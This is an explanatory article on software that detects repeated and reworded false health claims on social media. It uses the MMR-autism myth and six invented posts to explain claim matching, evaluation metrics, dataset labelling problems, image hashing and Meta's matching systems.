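# Automated detection of repeated and reworded false health claims on social media

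## The task, the basic terms and six example posts

Automated detection of health misinformation uses software to find false claims about health in social media posts. Many of these claims are old. A claim that fact-checkers refuted years ago comes back as a copied image, in new words, in another language or as a story about a relative, with nothing linking the new version to the earlier correction. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024) point out in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, a survey of the field, that much of what circulates is repeated and that people checking by hand can cover only a small portion of it.

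Public health agencies use such software to see which rumours are spreading. Fact-checkers use it to sort their queue and avoid checking the same thing twice, and platforms use it to decide which posts to label with a warning, move down the feed or remove. Of the 63 studies that Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation*, 34 dealt with monitoring and surveillance, which is how the agencies use it. One model in their review recognised anti-vaccine content on Instagram with over 97% accuracy, but they still consider moving from test data to working public health systems a central difficulty.

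### Why repetition matters

Many people use social media for health information. In a May 2026 survey of 2,480 American adults by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 31% said they did so at least once a month and 16% said they did so every day (KFF, 2026).

People also tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and readers mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that people rate repeated statements about 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. For news headlines,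 which are closer to what people see in a feed, the difference was only 0.17 standard deviations.

Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested health claims in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*. Their 160 participants read 30 health statements, half of them false, for six seconds each. They later rated those 30 and another 30 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). False statements they had already seen averaged 44.0, against 39.6 for new ones. Their willingness to pass a false statement on to other participants also rose, from 25.8 to 27.8 on a similar scale, and the rise in perceived accuracy accounted for this increase. These shifts are small, and repeated falsehoods still averaged below the midpoint, but the shifts followed a single earlier exposure. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory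 truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

Repeating a claim apparently makes it seem truer even when the wording changes. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition raised perceived truth by 0.63 of a standard deviation when the claim was reworded but kept its meaning, and by 0.36 when it was repeated word for word. The first figure rests on only 16 measurements and the difference could be due to chance, so the safe reading is that rewording does not weaken the effect. A tool that catches only exact copies would then miss reworded versions that readers find just as believable.

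Signs that a statement is false help if people see them around the time they first read it. With such signs, the effect of repetition reversed on average (−0.18), and people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. Bare labels had no reliable effect (0.04, from five measurements), while telling people afterwards which statements had been false had a large effect. This comparison also rests on few measurements, but it favours corrections over labels.

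Ratings in an online experiment are only indirect evidence of how parents decide about vaccines. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a systematic review in which few studies had measured real behaviour directly. It also cites a quasi-experiment from Italy, where media coverage of a supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine reduced childhood immunisation. This is evidence that the claim caused harm, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition.

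### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A tool may have to settle any of three questions about a post:

1. Is it a copy of a known post?
2. Does it make a claim that someone has already checked?
3. Is what it claims false?

Finding copies means comparing two posts. A near-duplicate is a post that matches another except for small changes, such as a cropped image or a changed word. Software can detect near-duplicates without interpreting what the post means or judging whether the original was true.

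Claim matching is the task of deciding whether a new post makes the same claim as a checked claim, whatever its wording. A checked claim is one on which a fact-checker or a health authority has published a verdict. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga describe the full process of automated fact-checking as a chain of steps: picking out checkable statements, ranking them by importance, gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and, in newer systems, writing an explanation. Claim matching runs alongside that chain and works only if someone has already checked the claim. When the system finds a match, it can apply the existing verdict to the new post and skip the slow steps.

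A program can judge whether a post is false without an earlier verdict on its claim. The common tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to put a post in a category, here misinformation or not. A large language model (LLM), a general text model that takes instructions in ordinary words, can do the same job. In both cases, someone has to define what counts as false. *Buffering against exposure to mental health misinformation in online communities on Facebook* takes one definition from Swire-Thompson and colleagues, "information that is contrary to the epistemic consensus of the scientific community". It also quotes a definition of health misinformation as a claim that is "currently false due to a lack of scientific evidence". The word "currently" matters because a verdict can go out of date while the posts stay up.

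Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, someone may repost a false meme to mock it, copying it perfectly without endorsing it. Detecting the copy does not establish the post's stance, which is whether it asserts the claim, rejects it or merely mentions it.

### One false claim and six posts

The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is a good test case because it is old, widespread and thoroughly studied. It goes back to a 1998 paper in the medical journal *The Lancet*. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), noted at a briefing that the study later proved fraudulent (UN, *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER*, 2025). WHO's vaccine safety committee examined a possible link between vaccines and autism several times between 2002 and 2012, and WHO then commissioned an update, *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025*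 (2025). The committee drew on 31 studies and again found no evidence of a causal link, according to *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

The claim still circulates despite all of these reviews. In another release from its May 2026 survey, an update on common vaccine myths, KFF (2026) reported that 66% of US adults had heard that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Among those who use social media for health information at least weekly, 37% thought this was definitely or probably true, compared with 16% of those who never do. The gap remains after adjusting for age, education, party and ethnicity, but this kind of survey cannot show whether the posts persuade people or whether people who already distrust vaccines seek them out.

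Official bodies do not all agree in public, either. In July, Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still described the sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that President Trump blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism in August, while the health secretary's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link. A matching tool cannot settle such a conflict and only returns the verdict its operators have stored. The examples below use WHO's verdict.

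The six posts are invented. The known post is a meme with the words "The MMR vaccine causes autism".

| Post | Content | Copy of the known meme? | Makes the checked claim? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A cropped re-upload of the meme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | "Those measles shots made our kids autistic" | No | Yes, reworded | Yes |
| C | Post B in Spanish | No | Yes, translated | Yes |
| D | "My nephew stopped talking a week after his jab" | No | By implication | The implied claim is |
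| E | "No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism" | No | Repeats it to deny it | No |
| F | "MMR can cause a fever" | No | No | No |

Post D is hard to classify because every word of it may be true. The boy may have had the injection and stopped talking a week later. Only the suggestion that the injection caused this is false, and the post leaves readers to infer it. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga note that researchers do not usually count statements about personal experience as verifiable claims, so a system built on the standard chain could discard D at the first step, before comparing it with WHO's verdict. Posts E and F pose the opposite problem. Both are true, but a system could match them to the false claim because E repeats nearly every word of it and F has the same form, naming the vaccine and something it can cause.

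### Embeddings and thresholds

To compare meanings, software first has to turn them into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that stands for a text or an image. A model learns from large amounts of data to produce these lists in such a way that items with similar meanings lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

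cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths. With only two numbers per text, a checked claim at (0.8, 0.6) and a post at (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so they are very close. A post at (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0 with the same claim. Because closeness depends more on meaning than on spelling, B can be near the checked claim although it contains neither "vaccine" nor "autism". C can be near it too if the model has learnt from several languages. But texts on the same subject also lie close together, and a small word like "not" may move a post only a little, so E may stay near the claim it denies.

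To turn closeness scores into decisions, the operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a post. Suppose a tool compares the words of each post, including the words printed on the meme, with the checked claim and produces these scores (invented, like the posts): A 0.93, B 0.86, E 0.84, C 0.71, F 0.66, D 0.48. With a threshold of 0.80, it flags A, B and E. A threshold between 0.66 and 0.71 would add C but not F. No threshold can flag C without also flagging E, because E scores higher. Classifiers also produce a score for each post, so somebody has to choose a threshold for them too.

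### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the tool should flag posts A, B, C and D, but it flags A, B and E. It correctly flags A and B. Post E is a false alarm (a false positive), and C and D are misses (false negatives). The tool correctly does not flag F.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag:

precision = rightly flagged / all flagged = 2/3

Recall is the share of posts deserving a flag that the tool did flag:

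recall = rightly flagged / all that should be flagged = 2/4 = 1/2

Researchers often combine the two in a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2/3) / (7/6) = 4/7, or about 0.57

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A tool with perfect precision that catches one false post in a hundred has an ordinary average of about 0.5 but an F1 of about 0.02, which better reflects how useful the tool is.

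Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms:

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A | 1 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| 0.80 | A, B, E | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 0.60 | A, B, C, E, F | 3/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | All six | 2/3 | 1 | 4/5 |

The tool that flags everything has the best F1 here, an absurd result that occurs because four of the six posts deserve a flag. In a real feed, the prevalence of false health claims (their share of all posts) is usually far lower, and the precision of a tool that flags everything would equal that share.

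Macro-F1 is a partial remedy. It computes F1 separately for each category and averages the results. The tool with the 0.80 threshold leaves C, D and F unflagged, but only F belongs in the category "not misinformation". Its precision for that category is therefore 1/3, its recall 1/2 and its F1 2/5. Averaging this with its F1 of 4/7 for misinformation gives a macro-F1 of about 0.49. The tool that flags everything never puts a post in the "not misinformation" category, so its F1 there is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.40.

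All these figures depend on counting A to D as the posts to catch. If the task were to find copies of the meme, only A would count, and the same three flags would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. If a fact-checker wanted to see every post that discusses the claim, including denials, A to E would count, and the flags would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/5.

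## How health posts are labelled true or false

Precision and recall compare a tool's flags with a list of right answers. That list was easy to write for posts A to F, but for real posts researchers have to build a labelled dataset, in which every post has a category such as "misinformation" or "not misinformation". A classifier learns from one part of the dataset and the researchers test it on another, so a wrong label can distort both what the classifier learns and how good it appears to be.

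### Collecting posts and choosing categories

WhaVax, a set of Portuguese messages about vaccines, shows the usual steps. In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) started with millions of messages, mostly about politics, sent to public WhatsApp groups in Brazil between 2020 and 2023. They kept those containing words such as "vacina" and "vacinado", or mocking or disguised spellings such as "vachina" and "v4c1n4". They also tried vaccine brand names but dropped them because they brought in too many messages on other subjects. The search left 84,640 messages.

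A keyword search limits what a dataset can contain. An English search for "vaccine" and "MMR" would miss post D ("My nephew stopped talking a week after his jab"). A tool could have perfect recall on that dataset and still fail to detect posts like D.

The team then removed near-duplicates by comparing the messages' embeddings and keeping one message from each group with very similar embeddings. This cut the collection by about 5%, to 80,257 messages.

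Then someone has to define the categories, and definitions differ. In *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, Liu and Yue (2026) review 100 studies and report that researchers use "misinformation", "fake news" and "rumour" in overlapping ways. Liu and Yue themselves count opinions, fears and personal experiences as misinformation only if they contain a false or misleading factual claim. Post D's label would then depend on whether an implied claim counts as one the post contains. The annotation guideline in *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) is broader, covering any "unverified" health claim and any claim that contradicts authorities such as WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Under this guideline, a post praising an untested remedy would be misinformation even if the remedy later turned out to work.

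Researchers who take their labels from fact-checkers have to reconcile many rating scales. *Checkovid* (2021) collected claims from 153 fact-checking sites, sorted the ratings into two classes and left out tweets rated as mixed, ambiguous or unknown. This step removes half-true posts, which still appear in real feeds.

### Annotators and Cohen's kappa

Four medical professionals labelled the WhaVax messages. They practised on two rounds of 50 messages and one of 300 while the team refined the instructions, then labelled 950 randomly chosen messages. A message counted as misinformation if at least three of the four said so, so a two-two split counted as "not misinformation". This rule gave 286 misinformation messages, or 30%.

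Researchers usually measure how far annotators agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both flag 20 as misinformation, neither flags 65, and they disagree on 15, so their observed agreement is 0.85. The first annotator flagged 30 posts in total and the second flagged 25. If they had flagged that many at random, both would have flagged a post with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, and neither would have flagged it with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

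Correcting for chance agreement matters most when misinformation is rare. If two annotators each flag five of the same 100 posts, but only two posts are flagged by both, they agree on 94% of the posts, yet kappa is only 0.37.

The WhaVax team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and got 0.65 in the last practice round and 0.621 on the final set. On a widely used scale, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. The four annotators, all medical professionals, agreed unanimously on 646 of the 950 messages and disagreed on the rest, nearly a third.

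Agreement can be much lower. Albalawi, Nikolov and Buckley (2022), in *Pretrained Transformer Language Models Versus Pretrained Word Embeddings*, had two physicians label 1,800 Arabic health tweets as accurate, inaccurate or unsure. Kappa was 0.377. Both physicians gave the same label of accurate or inaccurate to only 779 tweets. The researchers discarded the rest, which made the labels cleaner but meant that they tested their classifiers only on tweets that both physicians had found clear.

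Annotators in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) had trouble with satire, ambiguous claims and partly correct claims, and kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) traces most disagreements between two experts labelling cancer posts on Reddit to posts that might be asking about a false claim or asserting it, posts about personal experiences or alternative treatments, and posts where the evidence was unclear. More training for annotators may help with some of these, but careful people who know the medicine can still disagree about a post like D.

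A high kappa does not mean the labels are right. Two annotators who follow the same outdated guideline can agree on every post.

### Training and test sets

Researchers split the labelled posts into a training set to teach the classifier, a validation set to tune it, and a test set held back to measure it at the end. If copies of a post appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score well by remembering them. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports this problem in ISOT, a widely used collection of general news articles. With an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

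Even after exact copies are removed, one wording of a claim could be in the training set and another in the test set. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, describe a similar fault in three rumour datasets, where many similar posts about one event carry the same label. They propose keeping all posts about an event on the same side of the split. *Navigating the Kaleidoscope of COVID-19 Misinformation Using Deep Learning* (2021) describes splitting by date instead, with training on posts from earlier months and testing on later ones. Both methods are closer than a random split to what a platform faces, since its tool has to judge future posts.

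### How four health datasets were built

Three widely used English datasets date from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla (2021) released COVID19-FNIR, which contains posts from February to June 2020. *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset now known as CONSTRAINT, after the competition that used it. Cui and Lee (2020) built CoAID, which contains articles, short claims and related tweets. The table lists all three alongside WhaVax.

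| Dataset | Where the false items come from | Where the true items come from | False / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID19-FNIR | Fact-checks listed by Poynter, a US journalism institute | Verified Twitter accounts of news publishers | 3,459 / 3,790, without exact duplicates |
| CONSTRAINT | Fact-checking sites and social media posts | Tweets from 14 official or verified accounts | 5,100 / 5,600 |
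| CoAID (articles only) | Articles refuted by fact-checking sites | Nine health websites, including those of WHO and the CDC | 204 / 3,565 |
| WhaVax | WhatsApp groups, at least three of four votes for misinformation | The same groups, all other messages | 286 / 664 |

Only WhaVax takes both classes from the same place.

To label true posts in CONSTRAINT, a person read each tweet from the official accounts and marked it as real if it contained useful information on COVID-19, such as case numbers, dates or government policies. These tweets are mostly announcements and seldom address the false claims in the other class. The false class also mixes styles. One entry, "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19", is a true statement that looks like a fact-checker's summary of a hoax.

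Cui and Lee collected the tweets in the CoAID dataset by searching for the titles of true and false articles, which gave 10,439 tweets about false articles and 141,652 about true ones. A tweet that quotes a false headline in order to refute it would be in the first group. Training a classifier to treat that whole group as misinformation would therefore teach it to flag tweets that correct false claims.

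### Learning the source instead of the truth

When true and false items come from different sources, a classifier can tell them apart by recognising who wrote them, without using any medical knowledge. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In CONSTRAINT, the most frequent words in true posts include "cases", "tests" and "confirmed", while those in false posts include "video", "says" and "trump". True posts are also longer, averaging 32 words against 22. In WhaVax, misinformation is longer, averaging about 40 words against 22 for the rest. The datasets differ in language and platform, but a classifier that had learnt from CONSTRAINT to associate short posts with false claims would be relying on the reverse of the pattern in WhaVax's WhatsApp messages.

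Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, tested for such cues by giving a simple classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. CoAID was one of six claim datasets in which those words predicted the label suspiciously well. In another, TruthSeeker2023, posts containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" were consistently labelled "false". A model trained on it could learn to label any post that mentions vaccines false, including post F. Eight experts also judged whether claims from 29 datasets gave enough information to tell if they were true. They found that at least half of the claims did not, unless the reader could search the web. A classifier that scores well on such claims from their text alone must be relying on something other than evidence.

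Verma's audit shows how hard it is to remove the shortcuts afterwards. In ISOT, the true articles come from the news agency Reuters and the false ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only the subject category reached a perfect F1. Verma then removed that category, the agency's name and all duplicates, and F1 fell by only about one point, to 0.98. Even without the 1,000 most predictive words, F1 was 0.93, because the publishers' styles differ throughout the text. On a separate dataset of short political statements, the same models ranked true and false items little better than chance, though part of the drop may come from the change of format, since the statements are much shorter than ISOT's articles. ISOT is not a health dataset, but COVID19-FNIR also takes its true and false items from different publishers.

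The evidence on COVID19-FNIR itself is indirect. In *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, Sikosana (2026) found that simple models based on word and letter patterns scored as close to perfect on it as neural networks did, and suspects that differences in source and style explain the high scores. Albalawi and colleagues compare six earlier health classifiers, whose reported scores also vary with the labelling method. A study that took its labels from fact-checking and official websites reported an F1 above 99%, and one that judged tweets by their source reported 98% accuracy. Two studies with labels from health experts reported lower scores, an F1 of 70% and an accuracy of 84%. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that larger training sets may explain the higher scores, but models relying on shortcuts such as source and style would produce the same pattern, and the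 comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### What fact-check archives contain

Many datasets take their false items from fact-check archives. Fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a standard format that lets search engines and platforms read the claim, its source, the verdict, the date and the organisation that checked it. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 214,646 ClaimReview claims from January 2019 to April 2024. The claims came from 236 fact-checking organisations and were in 51 languages. About 37,000 of them (17.3%) concerned health and medicine.

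Across all topics, fact-checkers rated 76.3% of the claims false or misleading and only 4.3% true. The other 19.4% had unclear ratings such as "half true" or "missing context". Fact-checkers have little time and choose claims that look both doubtful and harmful, so the archive is poor evidence of how common false claims are in a feed.

Once the unclear claims are dropped, a program that always answered "false" would be right 94.7% of the time, although its macro-F1 would be only about 0.49. *MM-COVID* (2020), a multilingual dataset, added true items from official health websites because nearly all the material collected from fact-checkers was false. Adding true items from elsewhere reduces the imbalance but brings back the shortcut, since the label now goes with the source. Having people label ordinary posts from the same platforms, months and topics as the false ones would be better, but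 it costs far more. Claim matching avoids much of the difficulty because it needs only the checked claims and their verdicts.

### When a verdict changes

A label records what someone concluded at the time. One tweet labelled "real" in CONSTRAINT puts the number of COVID-19 vaccines in testing at almost 200, which was correct in 2020 but is now out of date. Cui and Lee list "COVID-19 is airborne" among the most common claims on Twitter in early 2020. WHO now accepts that claim, but it was then telling the public that the disease was not airborne, so a dataset labelled from WHO's advice that spring would have marked the claim as false.

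In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of false claims it removed. On 26 May 2021 it announced that it would no longer remove such posts, citing continuing investigations into the origin of the virus and advice from public health experts. Nobody had shown the claim to be true, but Facebook no longer treated it as settled. A dataset with only true and false labels has no label for such a claim.

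Until November 2025, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism stated that studies had found no link between them. On 19 November, although no new study had established a link, the agency replaced this with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk and a note saying that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. A program that collected headings from the site would therefore have stored the opposite verdict from one that collected the text below. Funk reported that the new wording was still there in July 2026.

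Under the guideline in *Speaking at the Right Level*, misinformation includes claims that contradict WHO or the CDC. Post B contradicts WHO, and post E now conflicts with the CDC's page. An annotator who followed the guideline strictly could mark both as misinformation, although the posts contradict each other.

### Whose verdict to use

Relying on official bodies is practical because they employ specialists, publish their conclusions and can examine far more evidence than an annotator with a few minutes per post. Their published positions also let people without medical training label thousands of posts consistently.

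Official advice can be wrong early in an outbreak, when rumours spread fastest, and it can change under political direction, as the CDC's page shows. The risk of mislabelling grows when researchers trust the source of a statement without checking the statement itself. *Cross-SEAN* (2021) collected tweets from government health organisations and labelled them genuine because of their source. Any mistake in those tweets would therefore be labelled genuine too.

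Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance, are a firmer basis for labels because readers can check how the reviewers reached their conclusion. For an old claim, such as that MMR causes autism, they should be given more weight than any agency's web page. But they take a long time, so there will usually be none to check a rumour about a new disease against.

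Panels of medical experts can judge new claims and read posts in context. They are expensive, and most of the expert-labelled datasets that Albalawi and colleagues list contain only a few hundred posts. Experts also disagree, as they did over the Arabic tweets. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes a more careful procedure, in which clinical experts rank the studies on a claim by relevance and quality and judge how far those studies support it. They record their own opinions separately, so readers can see whether a verdict came from the evidence or from the expert.

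Whichever authority the researchers choose, they can store its name and the date with each verdict and allow a third category for unsettled claims. Storing the name and date takes little extra work, since ClaimReview already records both. These records make it easier to correct labels later, though they don't settle which authority is right. After 19 November 2025, someone maintaining such a dataset could have found every label based on the CDC's page and checked it against the systematic reviews, without changing the labels based on WHO's verdict.

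## Finding identical and nearly identical copies

After a fact-checker rates a post false, a platform can look for copies of it in several ways. Post A, the cropped re-upload of the meme "The MMR vaccine causes autism", illustrates how well each one works.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. With an exact hash, such as MD5, identical files always give the same string, and a file that differs by one pixel gives a completely different one. A platform can store the hash of the rated meme and compare it almost instantly with the hash of each upload. But cropping changes the file, so this check misses post A. It would also miss a copy merely saved in another format.

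A perceptual hash depends on what the image looks like. Facebook, now Meta, released one called PDQ in 2019. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) described it as part of the company's own tools for detecting harmful content. PDQ shrinks the image to a coarse grid and describes it as a mixture of 256 patterns of light and dark. It then writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the others. To compare two images, the software counts the places where their hashes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 have a distance of 2. Unrelated images differ in about 128 of the 256 places on average, and PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match.

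Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, altered 225,887 images from Australian police investigations in several ways and measured how much each image's hash changed.

| Change to the image | Result with a threshold of 30 |
|---|---|
| New file format | 99.96% still matched |
| Shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side | Almost all still matched |
| Short text added in a corner | Most still matched, usually with a distance below 10 |
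| Opaque logo added in a corner | Just over half missed |
| Less than 5% cropped away | Distance already above 30 |
| About 20% cropped away | Nearly as distant as an unrelated image |

A crop moves everything relative to the frame and so changes nearly all the patterns, whereas text in a corner leaves most of the picture unchanged. PDQ will probably also miss post A unless the crop removed only a sliver of the meme. Computing extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of each image helped a little, bringing the average distance to the closest hash down to about 57. Catching crops this way would take a threshold of nearly 60, which Dalins and colleagues expected to produce many more false alarms.

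### Image embeddings

An image embedding can cope with crops if the model that produces it has seen crops in training. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, describe a model of this kind from Meta AI, called SSCD. During training, the software makes two altered versions of every picture by cropping, blurring or recolouring it or by adding text and emoji. The model learns to give both versions similar embeddings. For two versions i and j of the same picture, training reduces the quantity

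loss = −log( e^s(i,j) / Σ e^s(i,k) )

Here s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings divided by a small constant, and the sum runs over every image k in the training batch except i. The loss is close to zero only when i is much closer to j than to any other image.

This teaches the model to rank copies above other images, but a platform also needs one threshold that works for all images. Pizzi and colleagues therefore added a second term that pushes each embedding away from the nearest embedding of an image that is not a copy. They tested the model on a million known images and 50,000 new ones, of which 10,000 were altered copies. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is high only if the same threshold suits every image. The second term raised average precision from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100, and training on more kinds of edits raised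 it to 56.8. The test images were deliberately difficult, and a simple crop like post A should be among the easier cases.

SSCD has trouble with collages in which the copied picture fills only a small area. People who want to avoid detection exploit this weakness. Meta AI's *Detecting manipulated images* describes a copy-detection contest in which the most frequent evasive edit was pasting a fragment of one photo onto another.

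The model also largely ignores writing inside an image. *MONET* (2026) describes a large collection of images and the use of SSCD to find duplicates in it. Pairs with a similarity above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, except for some that shared a template but had different content. Two bar charts with unrelated data scored above 0.9, as did two cards with unrelated quotations. A meme with post E's denial printed on the original background could therefore match as strongly as post A.

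### Searching the archive and reading the words

A large platform cannot compare every upload with every stored image, so it uses nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored embeddings closest to that of the new image. A common method sorts the stored embeddings into clusters in advance, compares the new embedding with the centre of each cluster and then searches only the closest clusters. This is much faster but occasionally misses a match. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (Gusev and Xu) describes a Pinterest system for 8 billion images that generates candidates, selects among them and then groups the duplicates.

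Software can tell apart memes that share a background by reading the words in each candidate with optical character recognition (OCR) and comparing them with the words in the original. In *PIXELMOD*, Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. They took 50 images from tweets about the 2020 US election, searched for similar ones and checked the 11,825 results by hand. Of these, 9,785 had both a similar picture and similar words.

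| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ alone, threshold 32 | 0.992 | 0.798 |
| PDQ alone, threshold 40 | 0.975 | 0.838 |
| PDQ with threshold 90, then a text check | 0.990 | 0.979 |

The text check removes unrelated images, so the search can use a much looser threshold and find more copies. The recall of 0.979 is probably too high, though. Paudel and colleagues chose their settings on the same images they report results for. Those images had also all come from a hash search, so a copy cropped too heavily for that search to find could not count as a miss.

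Their text check is also lenient. It cuts both texts into short overlapping pieces and divides the number of pieces they share by the number of distinct pieces in both, a measure called Jaccard similarity. A score of 0.05 is enough to pass. Suppose the pieces are runs of four characters, ignoring capitals. The meme's sentence then has 26 pieces and post E has 38, and they share 20, so the similarity is 20 / (26 + 38 − 20), or about 0.45. E's denial would pass the check if someone printed it on the meme's background. A much stricter check might reject the denial, but would also reject copies with half the sentence cropped off. Paudel and colleagues designed the tool to give moderators a list of candidates, and a moderator could remove the denial from that list.

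### Meta's system

By December 2019, Facebook was using image matching to apply fact-checkers' labels to further copies of a post, and it began labelling identical content across Facebook and Instagram (*Combatting Misinformation on Instagram*). In May 2020 it described the model behind this work, SimSearchNet, in *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content*. The system checked every image uploaded to either platform, billions a day. In April 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on around 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 pieces per article. The May announcement also showed an image that the system had to leave unlabelled because its banner was harmless, though it looked almost the same as a false one. Facebook did not report how often the system wrongly labelled such images.

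SimSearchNet++ followed in November 2020. According to Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020), it handled crops, blurs, screenshots and collages better, and it used OCR to verify matches between images that contained text. Facebook called the system's precision "very high" without giving a figure. Between 1 March and election day that year, the company displayed warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content that people in the US viewed.

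The same announcement introduced separate models for posts that make an old claim in a new form, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe". One of them, ObjectDNA, detects an object from a known image against a new background. Another, LASER, produces sentence embeddings that work across languages. When these models found a likely new variation, Facebook sent it to fact-checkers instead of labelling it automatically. Facebook would therefore label post A automatically, but would at most send post B ("Those measles shots made our kids autistic") to fact-checkers.

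Meta still treats copies differently from similar claims. Its *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, covers countries outside the US, since the company was replacing its US fact-checking programme with community notes. Meta adds notices to content that is identical or almost identical to something a fact-checker has rated. It generally does not add them to similar claims that are worded differently, because a small change of phrasing can change whether a claim is true. Meta does not name its matching software, so it is unclear whether SimSearchNet++ is still in use.

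This rule keeps the meme's warning off post F, "MMR can cause a fever", which is true, but it also misses post B, which is false. A tool that compared only the wording, in runs of four characters as above, would give F a similarity to the meme of 0.10 and B only 0.07. Any threshold low enough to catch B would also catch F, so Meta's caution is justified on this point.

Software that compares meanings may do better, since B scored well above F in the invented example used earlier. But post E, which denies the claim, scored almost as high as B and is a much better example of the danger Meta describes. Because B's reworded claim is just as false as the original, Meta's reason is a weak argument for leaving B without a notice once someone has read it, though it is a good argument against labelling every similar post automatically. Under the rule, a person can avoid an automatic notice by typing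 out the meme's message in their own words.

### Independent audits

Meta has not published a miss rate for its copy detection, but outsiders have looked for copies that it failed to label. Their audits cover posts from 2019 to early 2021, so they describe older versions of the system.

For *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in 2020, Bengani and Karbal took more than 70 claims that Facebook's US fact-checking partners had debunked between 1 and 5 October 2020 and searched Facebook and Instagram for public posts that repeated them. They aimed to find at least 20 posts per claim and checked each post by hand for a label. Fewer than half of the more than 1,100 posts had one.

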